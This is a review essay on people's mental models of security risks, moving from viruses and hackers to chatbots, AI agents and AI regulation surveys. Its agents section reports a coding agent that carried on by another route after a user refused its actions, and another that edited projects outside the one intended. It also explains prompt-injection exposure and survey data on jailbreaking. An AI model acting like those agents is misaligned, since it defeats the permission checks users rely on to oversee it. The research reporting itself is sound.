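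| Hackers want big fish | Attacks on other people | There is little reason to act, so protection stays at its default settings |
| Hackers are contractors | Theft from large databases | Care over which companies hold their data makes sense; securing a home computer seems to add little |

Under the "buggy software" model, a virus can only arrive when somebody runs it, so antivirus software seems unnecessary to a person who is careful about downloads. That care does little against a virus that spreads without a click. The "big fish" model, by contrast, contains no technical error. A person could understand firewalls perfectly and still not bother with one because they think no hacker would be interested in them.

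The "graffiti artist" model can also produce misplaced trust. In a 2011 interview with Michigan Public, Wash explained that people who picture a mischievous teenager assume they would notice a break-in, whereas real intruders get in unnoticed. Someone with this view concludes that a computer is secure because it seems to be running normally.

### Why botnets fit the gaps

A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker has taken over and uses together, for example to send spam. Wash argues that botnets are hard to eliminate partly because they exploit gaps in the folk models. The attacker uses the machines against third parties, and the infection doesn't visibly harm the owner and can spread without the owner's help.

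People who believe in buggy or mischievous viruses expect visible problems, and think they would have to do something careless to get infected. People with the "graffiti artist" model also expect visible damage. Those with the "burglar" model expect a thief to want their bank details, but a botnet's operator may want only the computer and its internet connection. Those with the "big fish" and "contractor" models don't expect anyone to want a home computer. The "crime" model comes closest to describing a botnet, since it allows for a silent infection that spreads by itself, but people who hold it still expect the criminal to steal from them. None of the eight models includes an attacker who wants to use an ordinary person's computer to harm somebody else. Camp's infection analogy does, which is a point in its favour as a way to explain botnets.

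A wrong mental model can still protect the person who holds it. Someone who runs regular scans because they fear for their bank account may also remove botnet software, much as believers in the valve theory saved fuel at night for the wrong reason. Wash and Rader built a research agenda on this possibility in *Influencing Mental Models of Security*. According to a summary of their grant on Grantome, a model need not be technically correct to lead to good security behaviour. By that standard, an educator should ask which precautions a belief encourages before trying to correct it.

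Botnets also give the owners of infected computers little evidence that could change their minds, and even strong evidence can fail to do so. Thompson and McGill describe an explosion that killed 11 miners at the Moura coal mine in Australia in 1994. Signs that the coal was heating had been available for six weeks, but people at the mine dismissed them because they believed that coal took six months to reach a dangerous temperature.

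Most people were still unfamiliar with the idea of a botnet years after Wash's interviews. In June 2016, Pew Research Center (2017) asked 1,055 adult internet users in the United States 13 questions about cybersecurity. The typical respondent got five right, and only 16% knew the term for a botnet. Not everyone was unfamiliar with the idea, since one of the German interviewees mentioned that criminals might use home computers to build a network for sending spam. The argument compares what people believe with how botnets work, so it does not show that these beliefs caused infections. Showing that would take a study that recorded people's beliefs and then checked their computers.

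### From interviews to surveys

Wash picked his interviewees to find as many different beliefs as possible, so his study can't show how common any of them is. It also can't show that the beliefs cause behaviour. His abstract describes people using these beliefs "to justify ignoring expert security advice", but they may have decided to ignore the advice first. For example, someone who dislikes paying for antivirus software has a reason to favour a belief that implies they don't need it.

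The German study is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Kauer and colleagues interviewed 17 people in a first round and 9 in a second, for about 90 minutes each. They found all eight of Wash's models and three new ones: governments write viruses, governments employ hackers, and hackers pursue political or personal causes. German news had recently covered the "Staatstrojaner", spyware used by the police, and the study suggests that such reporting helped create the new models.

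The German participants who thought viruses were simply bad, or were buggy software, all used antivirus software and said it made them feel more comfortable. Kauer and colleagues note that, for the "viruses are bad" model, this differs from the American study. People who share a belief can therefore behave differently, and their behaviour may depend on something as simple as reassurance. The "big fish" model predicted behaviour better, since participants who described professional criminal gangs didn't think they were worthwhile targets and made no effort to protect themselves. But every participant held more than one model, which makes it hard to match a precaution to a single belief.

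Thompson and McGill tried to measure how common the beliefs were. They turned Wash's models into a questionnaire and collected usable answers from 609 adults in the United States, who ranked possible answers to questions such as who creates viruses and whom hackers target. Of these adults, 67% said the main purpose of viruses was to gather information for identity theft or fraud, and 82% gave hackers a similar purpose. 54% thought hackers would attack anyone, and another 35% thought it was a matter of opportunity. At most about 11% therefore ranked first either of the two "not me" answers, which came from the "big fish" and "contractor" models. These beliefs seem to have been uncommon in 2017, at least among people willing to fill in a questionnaire about security.

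Thompson and McGill used software to group people with similar answers, and settled on two groups for viruses and two for hackers, rather than one for each of Wash's eight models. They preferred solutions with few groups, so the number of groups isn't evidence of how people think. The larger virus group, 76% of the sample, mostly thought that viruses steal information, yet half of its members named mischievous hackers as the creators. This group combined parts of two models that Wash describes separately, which suggests that his models are better used as a list of beliefs that people combine than as types of person.

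About half of the respondents also reported whether they took five recommended precautions on their phones and tablets. People who thought hackers belonged to organised crime took an average of 2.41 of the five, compared with 2.01 for those who thought hackers worked independently. This difference is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = 0.034). The two virus groups averaged 2.26 and 1.97, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Thompson and McGill made six such comparisons and tested each at the usual 5% level, so a single p-value of 0.034 is weak evidence that beliefs about hackers are related to behaviour. Precautions on a phone may also be a poor test of the models Wash drew from interviews about home computers.

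In *Too Much Knowledge?*, Wash and Rader (2015) surveyed a larger sample, 1,993 internet users from a panel chosen to represent the United States. They measured how strongly people held five beliefs: that viruses create visible problems, that people can protect themselves against viruses, that viruses come from the internet, that hackers target home users, and that hackers target others. They also asked which precautions people regularly took. Many respondents held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and they were the least likely to report protecting themselves.

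This complicates the idea that wrong beliefs are the main problem. A definite theory, even a mistaken one, gives people a reason to take precautions, which a vague sense of danger may not. Wash and Rader conclude that more security education isn't always better and that different users need different messages. A lesson that replaced a firm but wrong belief with uncertainty could leave a person less protected. The survey can't confirm this because it compared different people at one time and relied on self-reports. A lack of interest in security might lead people both to give lukewarm answers and to skip precautions.

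The sources people learn from may explain why their knowledge has such gaps. Rader and Wash (2015), in *Identifying Patterns in Informal Sources of Security Information*, used software to find the main topics in news articles, web pages of expert security advice, and stories about the experiences of friends and family. The stories mostly concerned who carries out attacks, the advice explained how attacks work, and the news focused on their consequences. Someone who hears mainly the stories might therefore picture a hacker vividly without knowing which precaution would stop one. The study compared texts and did not test what readers learned from them.

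### Encryption and models of the internet

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Users rarely see it working and have to rely on signs such as the lock icon in a browser, which shows that the connection to a website is encrypted. Only 33% of Pew's respondents knew that "https" at the start of a web address means the same thing.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, describes earlier web security research by Dhamija and Tygar, who found that users took a picture of a lock within a web page as a sign of security. Anyone who builds a website can put a picture of a lock on it. A person with this belief checks for security before typing a password, but the check relies on something the attacker controls. Telling people to "look for the lock" could increase this misplaced trust unless they also learn where the lock has to appear.

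People have also had trouble using encryption. Herley cites a study by Whitten and Tygar in which most users couldn't successfully operate an encryption program. Later messaging apps removed much of this work by encrypting messages automatically. Many use end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device, not the company carrying the message, can unscramble it.

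In *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools* (2017), Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed 60 people about the messaging tools they used. The vast majority did not understand end-to-end encryption, which made them less motivated to choose a secure tool. A more practical obstacle was that people needed an app their contacts used, and the secure apps had separate groups of users and couldn't exchange messages with one another. Someone who understood encryption might still choose a less secure app because their family was on it. A researcher who asked only about encryption would probably have blamed people's use of less secure apps on ignorance.

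For *"My Data Just Goes Everywhere"* (2015), Kang and colleagues asked people to draw and explain how the internet works. People without a technical background gave simpler accounts that left out many of the organisations and layers that data passes through. People with more detailed models saw more threats to their privacy, perhaps because they knew more places where something could go wrong. Yet the researchers found no direct relationship between technical background and the steps people took to protect themselves.

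In that study, better knowledge changed people's worries but apparently not their behaviour. A small interview study could miss a modest effect on behaviour, and people with technical knowledge may sometimes have good reasons to skip a precaution. Kang and colleagues recommend putting more effort into systems and policies that protect people regardless of what they know.

### Whether ignoring advice is a mistake

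All these studies treat unfollowed advice as something to explain. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that ignoring it is often rational because following it costs more than it saves. For a piece of advice to be worth giving to everyone, it has to satisfy a simple condition:

cost of following the advice < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Herley's main example is phishing, in which a fake website or message tricks people into giving away their passwords. Experts advise users to check web addresses for signs of a fake. Herley uses an estimate that 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year and supposes that each victim spends 600 minutes recovering. The average loss is then 0.0037 × 600 = 2.22 minutes per user per year. If checking addresses takes a minute a day, it takes 365 minutes a year. Even if the advice worked every time, following it would take about 164 times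 as much time as it saved.

Advice that eliminated phishing would break even only if it took no more than about 0.36 seconds a day. (Herley gives this figure for advice that halves the risk, but his own formula gives 0.18 seconds in that case.) He also makes the comparison in money. He puts annual phishing losses in the United States at $60 million, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online, and banks usually refund the victims. A minute a day of all those adults' time, valued at twice the minimum wage, would cost $15.9 billion a year.

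Herley makes a similar case about certificate warnings, which browsers show when they can't confirm a website's identity. He found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Nearly all the warnings came from legitimate sites with expired or badly configured certificates, so users who clicked past them were responding sensibly to their own experience.

The arithmetic usefully corrects the assumption that more caution is always better, but it proves less than it seems to. The minute a day is an assumption, and someone who looks at the address only before entering a bank password would spend far less time. The estimate of victims comes from a population in which some people already take precautions. It can show that extra effort isn't worthwhile, but attackers would probably succeed more often if everyone stopped being careful. For example, Herley explains that phishing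 sites generally didn't use certificates because attackers didn't want to risk triggering a warning. The warnings may therefore have restricted attackers even if every warning users saw was a false alarm. Herley accepts that browsers can't do without certificates, and says that much security advice is beneficial and that he isn't encouraging people to ignore it.

Wash's interviewees ignored advice because, given what they believed about viruses and hackers, it didn't address any threat to them. They didn't describe making Herley's comparison between the minutes a precaution would take and the loss it might prevent. People who reason this way may still make the choice that Herley's arithmetic supports. Someone who never examines web addresses because "hackers only want rich people" saves the same 365 minutes as someone who has done the sum. But the same belief would also lead them to reject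 a precaution that takes almost no time, such as leaving automatic updates switched on. Herley's three detailed examples are password rules, web addresses and certificate warnings, all of which demand repeated attention. His figures don't establish that antivirus software or automatic updates take more time than they're worth.

Botnets raise a different difficulty because when an attacker uses a home computer against third parties, the owner has to protect the computer but others benefit most. Ignoring security advice may be rational for the owner even when it is bad for everyone else. This partly supports Herley, because correcting the owner's beliefs might not change the decision. It also means that we can't judge whether a precaution is worth taking by counting only the owner's losses. Protection that works by default avoids both problems, since it doesn't require the owner to understand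 the threat accurately or spend much time on it.

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested how well people weigh such costs when they know the risk. They recruited 150 online workers to use a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money. Participants could turn on two-factor authentication, which required a code from a text message at each login. The researchers told them the chance that a simulated hacker would empty the account (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much the extra step would reduce it (by 50% or 90%). When it cut a 1% risk by half, the protection was worth 2.5 cents (0.01 × 0.5 × $5), or about 18 seconds of a worker's time at the $4.97 hourly wage the study used. When it cut a 50% risk by 90%, it was worth $2.25, or about 27 minutes.

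In the first round, 48% of participants made the choice that paid best, about what they would have achieved by choosing between the two options at random. In the second round, 58% did. At the lowest risk, where the extra step never paid, only 33% left it off in the first round. At the highest risk, where it always paid, 63% turned it on. These figures rose to 46% and 75% in the second round, so people seem to have learned something from using the system. They also strongly tended to repeat their first decision, whether or not it had been a good one.

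Many participants accepted protection that cost them more than it saved, which doesn't fit the view that users reliably reject protection that isn't worth the effort. The results do support Herley's objection to giving everyone the same advice. In a rough calculation with invented risk levels, Redmiles and colleagues estimated that two-factor authentication for every 1,000 workers on the platform would cost $275 in time and save $148, while using it only where the savings exceeded the cost would produce a net gain of $96. But participants in the experiment knew the exact risk and how well the protection worked, whereas home users have to estimate both. A belief that hackers only want big fish would affect home users' estimate of the risk before they began to weigh the cost.

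## Interviews and surveys about chatbots and AI agents

Some people who confide in chatbots hold a version of the belief that hackers only target important people. One man who had told a chatbot about his struggles with his weight assumed that the company stored what he wrote. This didn't worry him, because "my life is nothing special" and anyone who broke in would be disappointed. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed him and 20 other people in the United States in August and September 2024 for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025). All of them used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT for mental health support at least once a month. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting people who already worried about it.

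### Confidences and health-privacy law

Seven of the 21 participants believed that what they told the chatbot was covered by HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, or something like it. HIPAA applies to certain healthcare providers and the firms that work for them, and most chatbot companies are neither. One man reasoned that since the chatbot had a database of research, it should also have access to the relevant laws. A college student remembered signing confidentiality papers with therapists and assumed that the terms she had clicked through for ChatGPT contained the same promise.

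The man who expected HIPAA to apply took no precautions, called privacy concerns "irrelevant" and thought his data "could only be used for good". A woman who doubted that any law protected her kept her messages "super anonymous". Their precautions matched their beliefs about the law, but other interviewees' did not. Another man expected the same laws to apply to chatbots and took precautions anyway. The student took none, but her reason was that she couldn't afford a counsellor and wanted help straight away. She might well have kept talking to ChatGPT even if somebody had corrected her about the law.

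Seventeen of the 21 participants admitted they had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used their conversations, yet none wanted to stop. Of the 11 who took no precautions, some thought it was pointless to try, some hoped their data would help other people, and seven said that relief now mattered more than possible harm later. Understanding HIPAA correctly would not remove any of these reasons. The study recruited only current users, so it missed anyone who had stayed away after learning that the law didn't apply. Kwesi and colleagues had no chat logs and relied on what people said they disclosed.

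Several of the precautions were misplaced. One woman muted her laptop's camera and microphone. The man who expected the law to protect him also used an ad blocker and a VPN, which hides a user's network address. None of these measures keeps typed messages from the company that runs the chatbot. A woman aged between 65 and 74 asked the chatbot to treat her as a 65-year-old character in a book, which still revealed her approximate age. Another user found the setting that stops OpenAI from training ChatGPT on her messages. This addresses one of the company's uses of them, but she wasn't sure OpenAI would honour it.

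The clearest link between beliefs and reported behaviour in the interviews concerned who people thought might misuse their data. People who thought of hackers often said they withheld identifying details, while those who thought of employers or insurers were more anxious but seldom did anything about it. Identity theft by a hacker is easy to picture and suggests an obvious precaution, but it is hard to tell which remark to a chatbot about a bad week might later lead to someone losing their job.

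### Removing names from a message

Ten of Kwesi's interviewees protected themselves, most by leaving out names, dates and other identifying details. Omitting these details makes it harder to find a person by searching stored chats for their name, but it does less to stop a language model from inferring facts the person never stated. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can anticipate and prevent such inferences.

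The 240 participants, all US adults, each read four short invented comments. Each comment allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes, such as age, occupation or place of birth. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight. The researchers then told them which attribute could be inferred and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it.

Participants rated the right attribute as "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time. Someone choosing at random among the five possible ratings would do so 40% of the time. They did best with location (67%) and worst with occupation (21%). A second score also gave credit for ruling out the seven attributes that the comment didn't reveal:

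score = ½ × (1 if the person spotted the right attribute, otherwise 0) + ½ × (wrong attributes ruled out ÷ 7)

Participants averaged 0.58, which the study compares with 0.40 for random answers. But someone who marked everything "unlikely" without reading the comment would score 0.5, because they would miss the right attribute but rule out all seven wrong ones. By this tougher standard, participants could tell very little about what a model would infer.

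Only 28% of participants' rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same instruction, succeeded with 50%, and a tool designed to remove personal details succeeded with at most 24%. In one comment, the phrase "driving them around" revealed that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which kept the clue. The researchers examined a sample of 124 rewrites by hand. About 60% used this kind of rewording, which worked 37% of the time, while replacing a detail with something more general worked 67% of the time. Both success rates are inflated because the researchers picked the sample to include similar numbers of successes and failures, but they suggest that using a more general detail works better than rewording.

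This study recorded what people believed and what they did, but their rewrites didn't follow from their original beliefs, because everyone learned the right answer before rewriting. In ordinary use, a person would first have to notice the problem. The participants were also protecting an invented stranger and may have tried less hard than they would for themselves. The rewrites do show that a person can know exactly what they need to hide and still choose a safeguard that doesn't hide it.

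### Where a hotel booking goes

When a chatbot uses outside services, a user's information can pass through several companies. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues asked 21 adults in the United States to book a New York hotel with two chatbots. Google's Gemini searched through Google Hotels, and ChatGPT through the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew where they thought their information had gone, explaining their drawings as they made them.

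The 21 participants drew Gemini in four ways. Four drew it as the main part of the system, collecting their details and passing them to Google. These four didn't extend their trust in Google to its chatbot. Another four saw Gemini as an interface for dealing with Google, and four more treated the two as the same thing. The remaining nine drew Gemini sending their details straight to the booking service, leaving out Google. All 21 drew ChatGPT in this last way, without OpenAI.

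Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues connect this with participants' simpler and more consistent picture of ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, they could tell from Expedia's logo where the search was going, and they already knew the company. Google's services were harder to tell apart.

The study's results suggest that the drawings don't explain much of people's worry. Nine people drew both chatbots sending details directly to the booking service, but eight of them worried about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT. If they pictured both systems the same way, that picture can't explain why more of them worried about Gemini. Google's reputation and familiarity with Expedia are likelier causes. The tasks also differed. ChatGPT couldn't complete a booking at the time and gave users a link to finish it on Expedia's site,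 and six people thought it didn't need a privacy notice because it hadn't asked them for anything sensitive.

People who held the same belief about a chatbot also made different decisions. One man who thought Gemini simply was Google would not give it his payment details because of Google's record on privacy. A woman with the same view said she probably wouldn't mind sharing hers, because she already knew the company.

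People who overlook OpenAI could misplace their trust, because they consider only whether they trust Expedia, although OpenAI receives the conversation first. The study can't show that anybody disclosed more for this reason. The researchers recorded what people believed and what they said they would share, but they supplied a shared account and invented personal details and stopped each booking before it went through, so nobody had to risk their own card number.

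### Hallucination as a failed search

Even some people with technical training hold mistaken beliefs about why chatbots give false answers. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) used three open questions to survey 63 senior computer engineering students at one university in autumn 2025. The questions asked students to give examples of hallucinations, describe how they recognised them and explain why hallucinations happen.

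Some students thought that the model searches a store of facts and makes something up when the search fails. One wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data". The researchers counted comments, not students, so it is hard to say how many students held this belief. Most comments instead attributed errors to the way models generate text, and over 40% of those mentioned statistical prediction. One student wrote that answers "are not retrieved from a database". In another 20 comments, students blamed the training data, and half of those comments mentioned gaps in it. Blaming gaps doesn't necessarily mean believing that the model searches a database, since missing data do cause some errors.

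The students also described how they spotted hallucinations. Of 96 usable comments, 54% described an impression, for example that an answer seemed illogical or too long, or seemed to have too few sources. The other 46% described a check. About seven in ten of these checks used another source, such as lecture slides or running the code, and the rest queried the same model again. Repeating a query can help because, as one student pointed out, an answer that changes each time is probably a guess. But a consistent answer can still be wrong, and asking the model for a source is a poor test because invented or incorrect sources were among the problems students reported most often.

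Shoufan and Esmaeil report explanations and checks separately, so their results can't confirm the natural expectation that the students who believed in a failed search were the ones who asked the model again, perhaps hoping for a better search. A good explanation doesn't seem to have guaranteed a good check. Most comments about causes were broadly right, and several students remarked that false answers can be very convincing, yet impressions were still the more common way of catching them.

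The answers have other weaknesses as evidence of what students believe. Students wrote them online under their own names, as part of their studies, and could look things up. One student said that the explanation came from "doing some research", so it may not be the idea that student uses when rushing to meet a deadline. The students' checks are also self-reported.

### What developers can see an agent do

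Agents act as well as answer, so their users have more to misunderstand, but also more to look at. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. All had used agents such as Claude Code or Codex, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer and often ask permission first.

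Practitioners understood these agents mainly through what they could observe. "I only understand the output," one said. Another took over when an agent claimed to have done something but didn't show the changes. In the survey, 73.9% said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they checked its reasoning, logs or record of steps. The survey combined these three in one answer, so we can't tell how many people relied on the model's own account of its work and how many on a separate record.

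Developers can check an agent's changes by reviewing them, but this may not show whether the agent also read a file or sent data. One interviewee could not tell what an agent's helpers were doing when several worked at once. Practitioners seemed aware that they could miss some of what agents did, as 62.6% of those surveyed sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. Even so, 73.0% of survey respondents said they fully understood how agents behaved, whereas almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The two groups contained different people, but follow-up questions in the interviews may also have revealed gaps in understanding that the survey's tick-box answers did not.

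The survey recorded choices as well as beliefs. The 107 people who answered the questions about permissions described their habits and limits as follows:

| Reported habit or limit | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| More willing to allow read-only access | 98.1% |
| More willing when the agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
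| Less willing to allow deletion of files | 69.2% |
| Would never allow access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never allow full administrator access | 56.1% |

Some of these limits depend on beliefs that are only partly right. Practitioners have good reason to prefer read-only access, because an agent that can only read can't delete anything. But reading still exposes the agent to prompt injection, and an agent that can read a password and reach the internet may be able to leak it. Denying the agent access to sensitive data helps prevent leaks but not prompt injection. Several interviewees also paid less attention when the agent worked inside a sandbox, which makes sense only for the tools the sandbox covers.

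One interviewee refused several actions while debugging with Codex. The agent then stopped asking and carried on, apparently by another route. The interviewee thought a refusal ruled out the whole approach, but it may have blocked only one way of carrying it out. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others too. Both users misunderstood what their agents were permitted to do and learned this only afterwards.

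Much of the careless approval happened because people were in a hurry or the requests were repetitive, not because they held a false belief. Better knowledge of how agents work wouldn't remove either cause. One person said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all looked alike.

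These answers are the closest the interview research on AI comes to recording choices, but they are still what people remember or intend. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure from Claude Code, whose users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users approve requests without checking them. It does raise the question of how often the 47.7% who say they read requests carefully refuse one. The survey results are totals for the whole group, so they don't show whether people who felt they fully understood agents were more or less careful than the rest. Because the researchers recruited partly through online forums and their own contacts, developers with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to answer.

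### How common risky uses are

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 adults in the United Kingdom in June and July 2024, choosing them to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Just over a third used a chatbot at least weekly. The final sample contained 906 of these regular users, of whom 601 used chatbots at work and 763 in their free time.

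A prompt injection can make a chatbot act in another program only if the chatbot both receives outside material and has access to that program. Many users had met one condition, and far fewer had met both:

| Behaviour | At work | In free time |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the chatbot material that someone else had made | 39.3% | 34.9% |
| Connected it to another program, such as email or a calendar | 23.6% | 15.6% |
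| Did both | 12.0% | 8.3% |

These figures measure exposure to prompt injection, not what people understood about it. Someone who uploads a stranger's PDF to a chatbot connected to their email may never have heard of the attack, or may know about it and accept the risk, and the survey doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also doesn't show how many of the files were harmful, and Grosse and Ebert note that actual attacks seemed to be rare at the time.

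They also found that people's concern about security and self-rated technical skill didn't predict whether they uploaded other people's material at work. The only factor that stood out as a predictor of connecting programs at work was whether the employer allowed chatbots. This may be because people follow workplace rules, or because companies that permit chatbots also supply the connections. Either way, a company can learn more about its exposure by checking its own rules and settings than by asking staff how worried they are. People who were more concerned about security were, however, somewhat more likely to remove sensitive details before sending a message at work.

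Over a quarter of the users had tried to get an answer that a chatbot had refused to give, which counted as jailbreaking in the survey. Roughly equal numbers did so for fun, to test the chatbot's limits, and to get particular information. One was writing a gory scene for a book, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. A company that treats every attempt to get around a refusal as an attack would therefore misjudge many of its users.

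Respondents were more often unsure than mistaken. When asked whether chatbot companies could use their conversations to improve the models, 53.8% didn't know, 35.8% knew that they could, and 10.5% believed that they didn't. Only 14.1% knew that they could opt out. A campaign to correct the false belief would address the 10.5% who held it, while most of the others need to hear about the opt-out setting. The figures are from 2024, when connecting a chatbot to other programs was newer, so they are best read as a baseline.

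### Metaphors, knowledge and willingness to use AI

Other surveys ask what people compare AI to, rather than asking about the details of how it works. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collects metaphors for AI from members of the public and measures how warm, competent and humanlike each makes it seem. People whose metaphors suggested warmth or competence trusted AI more and were more willing to adopt it, and the two qualities predicted trust about equally well. During the study, the metaphors became warmer and more humanlike but implied less competence.

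The connection between humanlike metaphors and trust in AI is weak. Across individual metaphors, the correlation between seeming humanlike and seeming warm was 0.17, so differences in one account for about 3% of the variation in the other (0.17² ≈ 0.03). It is also unclear whether metaphors affect trust or result from it, since a person may call AI a thief because they already distrust it. And a metaphor may not indicate how someone expects a system to fail. For example, two people can both call a chatbot a tool while only one of them checks its citations.

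Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people with less objective knowledge about AI tend to be more inclined to use it, the opposite of what most people expect. They found this pattern in data from several countries and in six further studies. Differences in how capable people thought AI was did not explain it.

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense of magic. People who know little about AI are more likely to feel awe when it does something that seems to need human qualities, and this awe makes them want to use it. The pattern changes for tasks that don't seem to need such qualities. If this is right, their enthusiasm comes more from having no theory of how AI works than from having a mistaken one. In Wash and Rader's study, home users with only weak beliefs about viruses were the least likely to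 protect themselves. People with no definite idea of how AI works may likewise be at greater risk than people with a wrong one.

Willingness to use AI doesn't show whether people trust it too much, since someone who finds a chatbot magical may still check its answers, and an expert who uses it less may not. Tully and colleagues warn marketers that emphasising AI's magic could lead people to overestimate what it can do. Their suggestion that demystifying AI could make it less attractive goes further, because people who have chosen to learn about AI may differ from others in many ways. Teaching a random group the same facts might not change their enthusiasm by the same amount.

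### Trust, perceived risk and support for regulation

Beliefs about AI could also affect policy through public opinion. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed the AIMS survey of 1,099 US adults, conducted from May to July 2023, in the months after chatbots became widely known. On scales from 1 to 7, people rated how much they trusted governments, AI companies and AI itself, how dangerous they thought AI was, and how much they supported slowing its development or banning some advanced forms of it.

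Perceived risk was the best predictor of support for a slowdown and for bans. People one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) higher on perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations higher in support for a slowdown and 0.59 higher in support for bans, with trust and demographic differences held constant. Adding perceived risk raised the share of variation in support that the analysis accounted for from 28% to 46% for a slowdown, and from 20% to 46% for bans. People who trusted AI itself were less supportive of both.

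The result for trust in government depends on what the analysis holds constant. On the single question about trusting governments, people with more trust were less likely to support a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28). When Bullock and colleagues held demographics and trust in companies and in AI constant, the relationship became slightly positive (0.09). This is probably because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies, and people who trust the companies tend to oppose a slowdown. Neither figure shows how a person's support would change if they came to trust the government more.

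The figures for perceived risk have the same limitation. Fear of AI may lead people to support a ban, but people who already want a ban, perhaps because they dislike the companies, also have a reason to rate the danger highly. A third factor, such as general unease about new technology, may also produce both answers. Part of the link may come from the questionnaire, since people who tend to agree with any statement would agree both that AI may harm people and that governments should ban it. One of the three questions about a slowdown was worded in the opposite direction, which partly guards against this. None of the questions about bans was, and perceived risk predicted support for bans more strongly than support for a slowdown. Bullock and colleagues checked for this kind of distortion and thought it unlikely to be large, but they accept that their check wasn't conclusive and that their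 data can't test causes.

A more elaborate analysis doesn't remove the difficulty. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023 to build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect answers that depend on one another. The arrows look like causes. But for any two answers, such as seeing AI as a risk and supporting a law, probability theory gives

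P(risk) × P(support | risk) = P(support) × P(risk | support)

The left side describes an arrow from risk to support and the right side an arrow from support to risk. Both fit the survey equally well. With more variables the data can sometimes rule out a direction, but the researchers also ruled out some in advance, such as any influence of attitudes to regulation on how much people read or talked about AI. That may be reasonable, but someone who wants AI regulated could well read more about it for that reason. Cremaschi and colleagues found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. Someone who opposes any law on AI will probably call those rules too strict, so support for legal requirements could also influence what people think of the EU's rules.

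These surveys also don't measure folk models of how AI fails. The risk questions in AIMS covered human extinction and harm to the respondent, other Americans and future generations, but not how the harm would come about. A person who thinks chatbots learn from whoever is talking to them and a person who understands prompt injection could give identical answers and support the same ban, but want quite different rules within it. To find out whether a belief about AI changes what people support or do, researchers have to change that belief in a randomly chosen group and compare the group with everyone else in the study.

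## Experiments on how people form expectations of AI

Some experiments on beliefs about AI let participants watch a system succeed and fail. Others give participants something to read or view about AI and vary its wording or message.

### From one answer to the next

People can't test a chatbot on every question before relying on it, so they see it answer a few and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), where f is the model, x′ is a question the person has seen it answer, and x is a new question. The value of b, between 0 and 1, is how likely the person thinks the model is to answer x correctly.

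To measure this function, the researchers asked people online how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed each person a model's answer to a different question and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks. With randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change it. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT picked out the first about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

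These guesses matter because they determine which questions people hand over:

performance in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Here h(x | f) is question x's share of the questions people hand over to the model, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary benchmark uses the same sum with a fixed set of questions, but in actual use people choose the questions based on what they think the model can do.

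Vafa and colleagues give an example from mathematics. Suppose there are 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only the arithmetic. Model B can do the arithmetic and the multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus. On all 300 questions, A scores 33% and B scores 67%, and B gets right every question that A does. A user who sees A fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic, and it scores 100%. The same user sees B solve a multivariable problem, concludes that it can do any mathematics and gives it all 300 questions, on which it scores 67%.

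B can still be the better choice, since it gives 200 right answers compared with A's 100. But it also gives 100 wrong answers that the user expected to be right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, B scores 200 − 100c and A scores 100. B therefore scores lower than A when a wrong answer loses more points than a right answer earns.

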